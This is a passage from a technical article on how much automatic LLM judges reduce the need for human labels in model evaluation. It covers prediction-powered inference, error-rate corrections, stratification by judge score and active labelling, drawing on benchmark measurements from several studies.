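R is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, and the gain is at most 2b. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that meets the condition can give a gain of at most 1.8, and if 70% are good, at most 1.4. The gain approaches two only if the share of good answers approaches 100% and the pool is very large. With ten judge scores per human label, a ρ² of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.82.

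### The same agreement rate can give different savings

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% accuracy, and a judge agrees with the human label on 900 of them. The number of human labels the judge saves depends on which 100 answers it gets wrong.

| Judge's errors | Good answers rejected | Bad answers passed | Average of p and q | ρ² | Gain, very large M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on good answers | 100 | 0 | 94% | 0.44 | 1.80 |
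| Same error rate on good and bad | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| Split evenly by number | 50 | 50 | 72% | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, all 800 passed answers are good, and the 200 failed answers are half good and half bad. Only the failed answers remain uncertain, so R is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and the gain is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, the most the theorem allows. When the errors split evenly between good and bad answers, the judge passes half of the 100 bad answers and the gain falls to 1.25, while a judge that passes everything gives no gain.

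An agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to predict savings. The average of p and q, which Dorner and colleagues call balanced agreement, is more useful because it weights good and bad answers equally. If B is this average, ρ² is at least 4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² and at most |2B − 1|. In their experiments, the actual gains were much closer to the lower limit than the upper one.

Even a judge with no bias and a high agreement rate can be useless. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good, and a judge passes a random 95% of them. Its average score is exactly right and it agrees with human labels 90.5% of the time, but its correlation with them is zero. A team using this judge wouldn't know that its bias is zero, and measuring the bias would take as many human labels as measuring the share of good answers directly.

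High agreement also does little to guarantee a correct ranking when a team ranks models by judge scores alone. At 90% agreement, a judge can bias a model's score by up to ten percentage points in either direction. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is therefore reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues calculate that a reliable ranking could require more than 99% agreement on every model.

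Savings are smaller still if the new model is right whenever the judge is right. In a task with two classes, the judge then shares every wrong answer the model gives and marks it correct, so its verdicts are negatively correlated with the truth. The tuned estimator can still benefit from this with a negative λ, but ρ² cannot exceed 1/9 here, which limits the gain to 1.125. The judge's raw scores also rank such models in reverse, because the judge would have marked each mistake correct, and a model that avoids one gets a lower score. Dorner and colleagues showed this by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to create two better, fictitious models, then grading all of them against GPT-4's answers.

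### Measured gains on benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues looked for gains above two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The ground-truth label was whether a model's answer matched the official key, so there was no rater noise. Each judge answered the same questions, and its answers served as a substitute key. The judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. The graded models included these three plus Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-405B and Llama-2-7B.

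The gains were below two, many of them well below, for every model except Llama-2-7B, which was much weaker than the judges. Even GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama-3-70B did not reach two. This strongly supports the limit, because a multiple-choice judge has an advantage that the two-class case lacks. If the model and the judge choose different wrong answers, the judge correctly marks the model wrong. The judge's agreement rate can therefore be higher than its own accuracy, so a judge exactly as accurate as the model can fall slightly outside the theorem's condition.

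When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, the gain was below two in all 57 subjects, even though a judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some of them. The gain was above two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama-3.1-405B judged GPT-4.

The researchers also tried replacing the judge's single answer with a probability. They took the probabilities that the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, assigned to the four options, and used the probability of the graded model's answer as the score, which allowed the score to reflect the judge's uncertainty. The gain rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A version of the theorem for such scores gives the same limit of two, under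 a corresponding condition on the probabilities.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged six chatbots from 2023, including itself. The gains came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. They were much higher than the 1.14 that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, probably because the labels differed. Dorner and colleagues combined each chatbot's battles against all its opponents, so the judge could achieve a higher correlation by recognising which opponents were weak. They also used the experts' majority vote and removed ties, which makes the labels less noisy. A third test used older models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The gain stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

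The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The theorem doesn't depend on the generation of model, but the measurements do. Two studies from 2026 provide newer ones, both on Chatbot Arena votes:

- Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge battles between Claude Opus 4 and three other recent models. The error rates they report imply gains between about 1.02 and 1.28. These are rough figures, because each error rate comes from only about 20 to 25 battles.
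- Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven judges on battles between Alpaca-13B, a weak model from 2023, and other chatbots. None of the seven had error rates that would give a ρ² above 0.5 at any win rate. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was among those closest to that level.

The seven newer judges are far more capable than Alpaca-13B, yet their gains would still be below two. The theorem cannot explain this, and it rarely applies to close contests. If a chatbot wins half its battles, almost any judge agrees with the voters more than half the time, so the theorem's condition fails. Noise in the votes is the likelier cause of the low gains. Neither study repeats the MMLU experiment with current models, so recent evidence is scarcer for tasks with clearly correct answers.

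### What a judge needs to exceed two

Larger gains require a judge that is better at grading than the model is at its task. Dorner and colleagues extended the theorem to judges that make at least ε times as many errors as the model, where ε is at most 1. The gain is then at most 2/ε, so a tenfold gain requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many errors as the model.

This is a minimum requirement, and a pass-or-fail judge has to be even better. Such a judge does best when its only errors are rejecting good answers, which gives a gain of b(1 + 1/ε). The table applies this formula to the model with 90% accuracy.

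| Judge's errors relative to the model's (ε) | Judge's agreement rate | General limit, 2/ε | Highest gain for a pass-or-fail judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1/2 | 95% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 1/5 | 98% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 1/10 | 99% | 20 | 9.9 |

A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts must agree with the human labels on 99% of answers to reach a tenfold gain. A judge that gives graded scores can come closer to the general limit, because it can give doubtful answers an intermediate score instead of having to pass or fail them.

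Disagreements caused by an unusual rater count as errors too, so a judge can agree with 99% of labels only if the raters are almost that consistent themselves.

Some tasks appear to meet these conditions well enough for gains above two. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini passed the threshold of ρ² = 0.5 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. On the same set, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with one annotator suggested a gain of 2.4. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human scores and found correlations of at least 0.80 for 36 of them. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest, at 0.88, followed by GPT-4.5 at 0.874. Correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 would give gains of 2.8 to 4.4 if they held across the answers of a single system, but a correlation calculated across the answers of several systems would probably overstate the gain for any one of them.

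A specialised judge is the second possible exception, where there are enough past labels to train one. In the chatbot measurements, training a reward model on earlier votes raised its gain from 1.09 to 1.33, which is useful but well below two. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised model, Jev Choice, alongside general language models. Using it first, with the best language model as a fallback, cut judging costs by more than half on six sets of labels, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Cheaper judging does not raise ρ², however, so it saves no human labels by itself. In all 84 cases where Jev Choice was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three language models, run at medium or high reasoning effort, was wrong in the same way, so the general judges could not catch these errors.

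Many companies also deploy small models to save money, and a leading model can grade these with far fewer errors than they make, as happened with Llama-2-7B on MMLU. But the limit of two can apply even with human judges. If expert labels are the standard and crowdworkers are the cheap judge, it applies whenever the crowdworkers agree with the experts no more often than the model is right.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

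Some estimators use the judge's error rates directly. The best known is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and corrects estimates of how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. If the judge passes a share A of all answers, the estimated share of good answers is

(A + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In the question-answering example, this gives (0.778 + 0.6 − 1)/0.54 = 70%, the true share. In practice, the team has to estimate p and q from its human labels, and dividing by 0.54 nearly doubles any error in the numerator.

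Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples this estimator is less precise than even plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. With randomly chosen labels and a very large pool, its gain is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), one less than the tuned estimator's 1/(1 − ρ²), so it beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition in terms of the judge's error rates and used it to assess their seven judges.

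On the Claude Opus 4 battles, with 41 to 49 human votes, the 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen estimator had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96. Such intervals are almost useless for a win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1. The tuned estimator's intervals were much narrower, at 0.27 to 0.30. By the usual formula, the same votes without a judge would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so there is no sign that the judges saved votes here, even with the better estimator.

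Maximum likelihood is a more efficient way to model the judge's errors. It chooses the values of b, p and q that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples it has the same variance as the tuned estimator, which is the lowest possible for a broad class of estimators. This complements the result of Dorner and colleagues, which covers only exactly unbiased estimators. Modelling the error rates therefore brings no advantage in large samples if the team has to learn them from the same labels.

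### Gains that depend on known error rates

The Rogan–Gladen estimator's one real advantage is that it can use human labels from an older set of answers. Suppose the team improves its assistant so that 85% of its answers are good, but has human labels only for the old version, which gave good answers 70% of the time. If p and q have not changed, the judge now passes 85.9% of the answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.859 + 0.6 − 1)/0.54 = 85%, which is correct. Plain PPI subtracts the old bias of 7.8 points and gets 78.1%, while the tuned estimator, which also includes the old human average, gets about 75%. Lee and colleagues also found in simulations that PPI was biased, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator was not, when the share of good answers differed between the labelled and unlabelled sets.

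The saving can be large because the team needs no new labels, but it depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. If the new version's style leads the judge to pass only 90% of its good answers, down from 94%, the estimate falls to 78.7%, more than six points too low. The team could not detect this error without labels for the new version. Error rates may well change between models. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified 74% of Claude Opus 4's losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 44% of its losses to Qwen3-235B, although both figures come from small samples.

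Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculated how much known error rates would be worth. If the team knows p and q exactly, the gain from maximum likelihood is

gain = 1 + ((M − n)/n) × ρ²

Each answer that only the judge has scored then counts as ρ² of a human label, and the gain has no upper limit. The table compares the estimators for the lenient judge, with 200 human labels and 2,000 judge scores. The tuned gain is 1.47 rather than the earlier 1.48 because the earlier calculation rounded the judge's correlation up to 0.6.

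| Estimator | What it assumes about p and q | Gain | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, rates estimated from the 200 labels | Nothing extra | 0.47 | 94 |
| Plain PPI | Nothing extra | 1.30 | 260 |
| Tuned PPI or maximum likelihood | Nothing extra | 1.47 | 294 |
| Maximum likelihood with known rates | Exact values known | 4.2 | about 840 |

The step from 1.47 to 4.2 comes entirely from the assumption. If the team assumes that the judge passes 97% of good answers when the true rate is 94%, the estimate is about three percentage points too low, roughly as much as its stated 95% margin. Adding judge scores makes this worse, since the margin shrinks while the bias remains. The team also can't learn the rates well enough from its 200 labels, because only about 60 of them are for bad answers. With so few, it could estimate the judge's 40% rate of wrong passes only to within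 about 12 points. Estimating the rates precisely would take many more human labels, which have to be subtracted from the savings.

Shen and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no outside knowledge. They use the human labels to calculate a plausible range for each error rate, then fit the model by maximum likelihood with both rates restricted to those ranges. This adds a small bias but reduces the variance, which can lower the total squared error when labels are scarce. They tested the method by estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best unstratified estimators. With separate ranges for groups of answers, it was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative.

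A 9% reduction has the same effect as about 1.1 times as many labels, which would raise the lenient judge's gain from 1.47 to about 1.6. The improvement was largest with few labels. Shen and colleagues' theory covers error rates fixed in advance, but not ranges estimated from the same labels as the final result.

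## Checking whether answers are supported by their sources: gains from grouping by judge score

Some question-answering systems cite a source with each answer, and their developers want to know how often the source supports the answer. Raters can check this by reading the source, so personal taste matters much less than when they choose between two chatbots. The public dataset AttributedQA contains raters' verdicts for 19 systems that answered the same 1,000 questions. For many of these systems, a team could halve the squared error of its estimate by using the automatic judge's scores only to draw a balanced sample for the raters.

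Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured this by hiding all the human labels, revealing only those each method selected, and comparing the resulting estimate with the average of all the labels. They did the same with human preferences from Chatbot Arena and two other collections.

### How grouping by score works

Suppose a judge has given 1,000 answers a score between 0 and 1, and the team can collect 250 human labels. The team sorts the answers by score and cuts the list into five groups of 200. The table shows what the raters would find if they read all 1,000 answers. The last column is needed only when the team later considers unequal allocation.

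| Judge score | Answers | Supported by source | Labels, equal shares | Labels, best unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 200 | 5% | 50 | 32 |
| Second | 200 | 20% | 50 | 59 |
| Third | 200 | 50% | 50 | 74 |
| Fourth | 200 | 85% | 50 | 53 |
| Highest fifth | 200 | 95% | 50 | 32 |

The true share is 51%. A plain random sample of 250 answers contains about 50 from each group, but rarely exactly 50. If it includes 60 from the highest group and 40 from the lowest, it will have about nine too many supported answers, and the estimate will be 3.6 points too high.

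Stratification prevents this kind of accident. The team draws exactly 50 answers at random from each group, averages the human labels within each group, and then averages the five results, weighting them by group size if the groups differ in size. The judge's scores don't enter the final calculation, and the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the sample within each group is random.

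The variance of the human labels across all 1,000 answers is 0.250, of which 0.123 comes from differences between groups and 0.127 from differences within them. Stratification removes the between-group part, so plain sampling has 1.98 times the squared error of stratified sampling, and stratifying shrinks the 95% margin from ±5.4 points to ±3.8. In general, if differences between groups account for a share v of the variance, the ratio of squared errors is 1/(1 − v). Here v takes the place of ρ² in the formulas for the tuned estimator.

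### Measured gains over plain sampling

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues labelled a quarter of each pool and formed ten score groups. Where a dataset already had categories, such as coding and science questions, they formed ten groups within each category and kept the categories for plain sampling too. The judge on AttributedQA was AutoAIS, a model trained to decide whether one text supports another. The judges on the preference data were Mistral-Small-3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, and Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026. Both of these judges scored every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

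| Human labels | Judge | Squared error of plain sampling (stratified = 1) | Gain in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Mistral | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| AlpacaFarm | Mistral | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 1.62 | 1.40 |
| AttributedQA, RTR + rerank | AutoAIS | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| AttributedQA, RTR-10 | AutoAIS | 1.74 | 1.47 |
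| AttributedQA, Post-6 | AutoAIS | 2.07 | 1.63 |
| AttributedQA, Post-7 | AutoAIS | 2.96 | 1.99 |

The "RTR" systems retrieve a document and then write an answer from it, while the "Post" systems write the answer first and then look for a supporting document.

The last two columns differ because the human labels cover so much of the pool. When a team labels n of M items and wants the average for exactly those M, the squared error of plain sampling is proportional to 1/n − 1/M, which reaches zero once the team has labelled everything. With 250 of 1,000 items labelled, this is 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003. Halving it to 0.0015 takes 400 labels, since 1/400 − 1/1,000 = 0.0015. A method that halves the error therefore does the work of 400 labels with 250, a gain of 1.6. For an error ratio r,

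gain = r / (1 + (r − 1) × n/M)

An error ratio of 100 would give a gain of only 3.9 here, because the gain can't exceed M/n, which is 4. If the team had labelled only 10 of the 1,000 items, halving the error would be equivalent to almost doubling the number of labels. The formula is equivalent to 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)) with v in place of ρ², so the gain in labels is the same whether the team cares only about this pool or also about future answers.

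When r is 2, about 143 stratified labels give the same precision as 250 plain ones, a saving of 43%. This is more than the 37.5% you would expect from a gain of 1.6, because a smaller sample covers less of the pool.

On Chatbot Arena, an error ratio of 1.16 means that the groups explain 14% of the variance in the votes, close to the 12% that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4. On AttributedQA, the groups explain 52% of the variance for Post-6 and 66% for Post-7, although the judge, AutoAIS, is a much older model than Qwen3.8. The task evidently matters more here than the judge's age.

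Less noise in the labels probably explains part of the difference, since each AttributedQA label is the majority verdict of five raters. The preference data show a similar pattern. The gain is smallest on Arena, where each label is one visitor's vote, and larger on AlpacaFarm, where nearly every label averages four votes. It is largest on HelpSteer3, whose publishers had already removed the pairs that raters disagreed about most. Some of the higher gain therefore comes at extra cost, since a label from five raters costs more than a label from one.

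To check that the gains came from the judge's scores, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random and formed new groups. On average, the error was within about 0.1% of the error from plain sampling, so grouping by a useless judge's scores brings no real benefit but does little harm.

### Why correction adds little after grouping

A team could also use the scores within each group, applying the control-variate formula, H + λ(A − L), to correct for sampled answers that scored slightly higher or lower than the rest of their group. Liu and colleagues calculated the most this could help by using all the human labels to find the best λ for each group. Even then, the squared error fell by only 1.00% to 3.48% on the preference data and 1.46% to 5.27% on AttributedQA.

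Correction and stratification both deal with samples whose scores are unusually high or low. Correction adjusts the estimate after labelling, while stratification prevents most of the imbalance. If the team groups answers by the verdict of a pass-or-fail judge, every answer in a group has the same score, so correction adds nothing. For the lenient judge in the earlier question-answering example, the error ratio for a fixed pool is 1.55 with either method.

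On the preference data, linear correction without score groups reduced the squared error by about 5% to 38%, and ten score groups without correction reduced it by 7% to 38%. Liu and colleagues also tried curved corrections, but these too made almost no difference once there were ten groups.

When the researchers instead estimated a separate λ for each of the ten groups from the revealed labels, noise in these estimates raised the squared error by 3% to 9% on all the preference data. With a single λ shared between groups and a penalty on large values, the error stayed within 0.5% of the uncorrected estimate's error.

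How much a new method appears to help therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Correction seems to greatly improve on plain sampling but adds a negligible amount over stratified sampling. Similarly, one method that picks individual answers for labelling had a lower error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but beat stratified sampling for only four.

### Earlier measurements with interval widths

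Two overlapping groups of Google researchers tested grouping by judge score in 2024. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of labels, then sorted it into groups, which also works for labels a team already has. They then applied plain PPI within each group. Their data included two AttributedQA systems and Seahorse, a collection of multilingual summaries with raters' answers to several questions about each one. The table gives the width of the 95% interval with 300 human labels, as a percentage of the human-only width, with the gain in brackets.

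| Method | Seahorse: source supports summary | Seahorse: summary has main idea | AttributedQA, RTR-10 | AttributedQA, Post-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPI | 87% (1.31) | 97% (1.07) | 91% (1.20) | 86% (1.37) |
| Tuned PPI | 85% (1.39) | 93% (1.16) | 83% (1.47) | 79% (1.61) |
| Plain PPI in five score groups | 84% (1.42) | 93% (1.16) | 78% (1.65) | 71% (1.99) |
| Tuned PPI in up to five fitted groups | 81% (1.53) | 90% (1.23) | 73% (1.90) | 67% (2.24) |

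The researchers used the human labels to help choose the boundaries of the "fitted" groups. In 1,000 repeated samples, the intervals from all four methods had at least the stated 95% coverage.

These results agree well with the newer ones. The error ratios that Liu and colleagues found for RTR-10 and Post-6 imply gains of about 1.6 and 1.9 with a pool as large as the one Hofer and colleagues used, and the measured gains were 1.65 and 1.99. The two Seahorse columns also support the view that the task matters. Both cover the same summaries with similar judges, but the gain is clearly larger when judging whether the source supports the summary than when judging whether the summary captures the main idea.

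On AttributedQA, five groups did better than tuned PPI, which suggests that the share of supported answers follows a curve as the judge's score rises, since groups can follow a curve in steps. On these datasets, five score groups needed somewhere between 100 and 150 labels to overtake plain PPI. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten groups, or fewer when labels are scarce. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, splitting each of four categories into ten groups left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each, and five groups per category gave a lower error.

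In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) fixed the number of labels in each of ten groups before labelling, and tuned a separate λ for each group. Their method, StratPPI, made intervals up to 20% narrower than human labels alone on Seahorse, compared with 10% for tuned PPI. On AttributedQA, the reduction was up to 30%, compared with 20%. StratPPI's reductions of 20% and 30% correspond to gains of about 1.6 and 2.0. Fisch and colleagues also state that 300 labels on Seahorse were equivalent to about 600, but a doubling would require intervals 29% narrower. Hofer and colleagues measured gains of 1.42 to 1.53 on the same Seahorse question, so a gain of about 1.5 is more plausible.

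### A claim of 60% fewer labels

Hofer and colleagues write in their conclusion that an interval 85% as wide as the human-only interval implies "60% fewer labeled examples". The usual conversion gives a reduction of 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.

The 60% comes from a different comparison. For ten question-answering systems with about 300 human labels each, the researchers grouped the answers by the verdict of a language model, Gemini Pro. They looked for the fewest human labels that, combined with the judge, gave an interval as narrow as the full set of human labels alone. They report that "only 60% of the data" needed labels, which would be a saving of 40%, but they give 60% as the saving in their conclusion. The averages they list, 161.5 labels in place of 296.3, would mean labelling 55%.

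This search also used a better version of the judge, which compared the answer's wording with known correct answers whenever Gemini Pro gave no clear verdict. With this judge, the intervals were 81% as wide as those from human labels alone, which implies a saving of 34%. Hofer and colleagues calculated that matching this width with human labels alone would take a sample of 465, 57% more than they had, which corresponds to a saving of 36%. The search for the smallest sufficient sample probably gave a larger saving because it could stop at a sample that happened to produce a narrow interval. A saving of about a third is the most credible figure for this experiment.

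### Giving some groups more labels

In the example with five groups, nearly all the answers in the lowest group are unsupported, so 50 labels there give little information. Half the answers in the middle group are supported, so its average is much harder to estimate. In the best allocation, each group's number of labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. In the example, this moves 36 labels from the outer groups to the middle three and reduces the squared error by another eighth.

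The team doesn't know these standard deviations before labelling. Fisch and colleagues proposed estimating them from the judge's confidence, and Liu and colleagues tested a version of this rule. On AttributedQA, the rule predicts a variance of s(1 − s) for a group with average score s. A group with an average score of 0.5 gets many labels, and one with 0.99 gets very few.

Squared error was lower than with equal shares for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems and higher for six. The largest reduction was 49.5%, for RTR-2. The human labels in that system's five lowest-scoring groups had no variation, so the rule could safely move labels to other groups.

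The worst result was an increase of 71.7%, for Post + rerank. In its highest-scoring group, the judge's scores were almost 1, but the raters found support for only 77% of the answers. Based on these scores, the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to 5, which made its contribution to the squared error more than six times as large. The other reranking system, RTR + rerank, had the second-largest increase, at 51%. If these systems use the judge or a similar model to choose their sources, that could explain both failures, because they would tend to select sources that the judge overrates.

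Overconfidence was a general problem. When Liu and colleagues moved the judge's probabilities closer to 0 and 1, the error rose in 26 of 27 comparisons. Moving them towards the middle reduced it in 20. The error changed less on the preference data, ranging from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase. Even a perfect allocation would have reduced the error by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena.

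A simple safeguard is to spread the first fifth of the labels evenly across the groups and allocate only the rest by judge confidence. This gave a lower error than equal shares for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. It raised the error for Post + rerank by 25% rather than 71.7%, and still cut the error for RTR-2 by 51%. The team can set the number of labels in each group in advance, so it doesn't need a second round of labelling.

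### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A team could instead use the first fifth of its labels as a pilot, measure where raters and the judge disagree, and allocate the remaining labels accordingly. Liu and colleagues found that a rule based on the pilot alone had a higher error than the safeguarded confidence rule for all 19 systems. With 250 labels and ten groups, the pilot has only five labels per group, too few to measure variation reliably.

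Averaging the two rules gave a lower error than the confidence rule for 17 of the 19 systems, with a typical reduction of about 7%. But it helped in only one of the eight preference comparisons.

The mixture also made the usual 95% confidence intervals unreliable. They contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. When the allocation was based on the pilot alone, this coverage fell to between 75% and 91%. Coverage was 94% to 95% with the confidence rule, whose allocation doesn't depend on human labels.

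One cause is bias. Suppose sources support 85% of the answers in a high-scoring group. There is a 44% chance that all five pilot labels are positive. The group then looks uniform, so the team collects few more labels from it, and the misleading pilot dominates the group's average. If the pilot includes some negative labels, the team collects more labels, which dilute the negative ones. As a result, overestimates and underestimates no longer cancel.

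Liu and colleagues also tested an unbiased way of combining the pilot with the later labels, but its intervals covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was usually too low, though occasional very high values made it right on average. Coverage rose to 94% to 95% when they used the true variance, which a team would not know in practice. A team that needs an interval as well as an estimate is therefore safer fixing its allocation in advance. Even with a fixed allocation, coverage can be too low when some groups have very few labels. With 100 labels and the original confidence rule, it was only 86% for Post + rerank.

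### Choosing the best system

Developers often want to know which system is best rather than the exact score of each. Liu and colleagues simulated this choice among the 19 systems. With 250 labels per system, they picked the best one in 99.1% of simulations using equal shares and 97.2% using the original confidence rule, even though the rule reduced the error for 13 systems. With 100 labels per system, they picked the best one in 89.9% of simulations using equal shares and 85.8% using the confidence rule.

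RTR + rerank was actually the best system, but the rule had raised the squared error of its score by 51%. More precise scores for systems in the middle of the table couldn't make up for that.

Using the same questions for every system also helps, because a sample of unusually easy questions raises all the scores together and mostly preserves the differences between them. With equal shares and 250 labels per system, the team put 6.7% of all pairs of systems in the wrong order when the systems shared a random ordering of the questions, and 7.8% when each had its own. By interpolation, reaching 6.7% without sharing would take about 320 labels per system. The confidence rule loses part of this advantage because it has raters label different questions for different systems.

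Hofer and colleagues measured how many human labels a judge saves when comparing two systems. They took 59 pairs of AttributedQA systems that differed clearly on the full set of human labels, and turned the verdicts on each question into a win, a loss or a tie. With 100 human labels, an ordinary test detected the difference in 54% of the pairs, while a test that also grouped the questions by the judge's verdict detected it in 76%. The ordinary test needed 200 labels to reach 79%, so the judge saved nearly half of the labels. With 200 labels, the grouped test detected the difference in 94% of the pairs.

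## Larger reported gains: choosing which items to label and reusing other models' results

Two studies report gains of more than four, well above those measured for chatbot votes or source checking. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, report a gain of 4.2 in a study of polite language. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, report 5.0 on benchmark scores. The first figure is for estimating a regression coefficient, and the second counts questions put to a model, with an answer key in place of raters, so neither measures the human labels saved in estimating an average verdict.

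Both studies use active labelling, which means choosing items for labelling with unequal probabilities and favouring those where the judge seems unsure.

### How active labelling works

Suppose a judge has graded 2,000 answers, 70% of which are good, and the team can collect 200 human labels. The judge is wrong on 12% of the answers, with as many wrong passes as wrong fails. It is confident about 1,500 answers and gets 4% of them wrong. It is unsure about the other 500 and gets 36% of them wrong. A random sample would put about 150 of the 200 labels in the confident group, where nearly every label would confirm the judge's verdict.

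As Gligorić and colleagues explain, Zrnic and Candès showed in 2024 that the best probability of selecting an item is roughly proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. For a pass-or-fail judge, the expected squared error is the error rate. The square roots of the error rates here are 0.2 for confident answers and 0.6 for unsure ones, so an unsure answer should be three times as likely to go to a rater as a confident one. That means labelling 20% of the unsure answers and 6.7% of the confident ones, or about 100 from each group.

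The judge would be wrong on about 20% of these 200 answers, compared with 12% of the whole pool. To correct for this, the team divides each labelled item's contribution by its selection probability, so a label counts 5 times in the unsure group and 15 times in the confident one. Write π for an item's selection probability, and let S be 1 if the item was labelled and 0 if not. The estimate is the average over all M items of

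λJ + (Y − λJ) × S/π

Over repeated draws, S/π averages to one for every item. The two λJ terms then cancel, leaving the average of Y, however biased the judge is. This requires every item to have some chance of being selected, including those the judge seems certain about.

With λ fixed at 1, 200 random labels plus the judge would give a gain of 1.63 in this example, and 200 actively chosen labels would give 2.12. Active selection would thus raise the gain by 30%. But if the judge's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy and it was wrong on 12% of both groups, the same selection probabilities would give a gain of 1.32, less than random labelling. The judge's mistakes in the "confident" group would be three times as common as the team expected, and each one found would count 15 times.

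Tuning λ does not protect against this. Gligorić and colleagues state in their abstract that their results are guaranteed to be "no less accurate than if we only relied on human annotations". In their discussion, they guarantee only that, for any given selection probabilities, using the judge's scores does no harm. They acknowledge that badly chosen probabilities can make the estimate worse than one from randomly chosen human labels alone.

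The potential gain from selection depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. With a very large pool, the best probabilities reduce the variance of the correction by a factor of

average error rate / (average square root of the error rate)²

This factor would be 5 if all the errors fell evenly within a known fifth of the items, and 1 if the error rate were the same everywhere. Chatbot votes are close to the second case. GPT-5.2 disagreed with about 32% of Arena voters. Even if its confidence could split the battles into one half with 20% disagreement and another with 44%, the factor would be only 1.04. This is consistent with the small benefit of allocating labels unequally between score groups on Arena.

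### Politeness, stance and media bias

Gligorić and colleagues tested active labelling on three public collections with human labels: 5,480 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, labelled for politeness; 2,300 headlines, labelled for whether they treat global warming as a serious concern; and 2,000 news articles, labelled as left, centre or right. GPT-4o labelled each text and then, in response to a second prompt, gave the probability that its label was correct. A small model learned from the human labels collected so far to predict GPT-4o's errors from this stated confidence. Its predictions determined how likely each later text was to be selected for human labelling.

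Only two of the five quantities they estimated were averages, namely the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. Two others were regression coefficients relating hedging words ("perhaps", "I think") and first-person plurals ("we", "our") to perceived politeness. The fifth was an odds ratio comparing headlines with and without affirming words such as "proven".

The table gives the gains over using only human labels, with 500 labels and averaged over 100 trials. The comparison method chose items to label at random and kept λ at 1. The target coverage was 90%.

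| Quantity | Gain, active labelling with tuned λ | Gain, random labelling with λ = 1 | Ratio of the two | Coverage, active | Coverage, GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.56 | 95% | 52% |
| Effect of first-person plurals | 4.19 | 0.92 | 4.56 | 94% | 69% |
| Odds ratio for headlines | 2.03 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 96% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 97% | 2% |
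| Share of right-leaning articles | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 91% | 90% |

The ratio in the fourth column combines the effects of selection and tuning, because the two methods differ in both. For the two averages, the ratios are only 1.08 and 1.02, so nearly all of the gain came from the ordinary correction with randomly chosen labels. The gains for both averages were well within the usual range.

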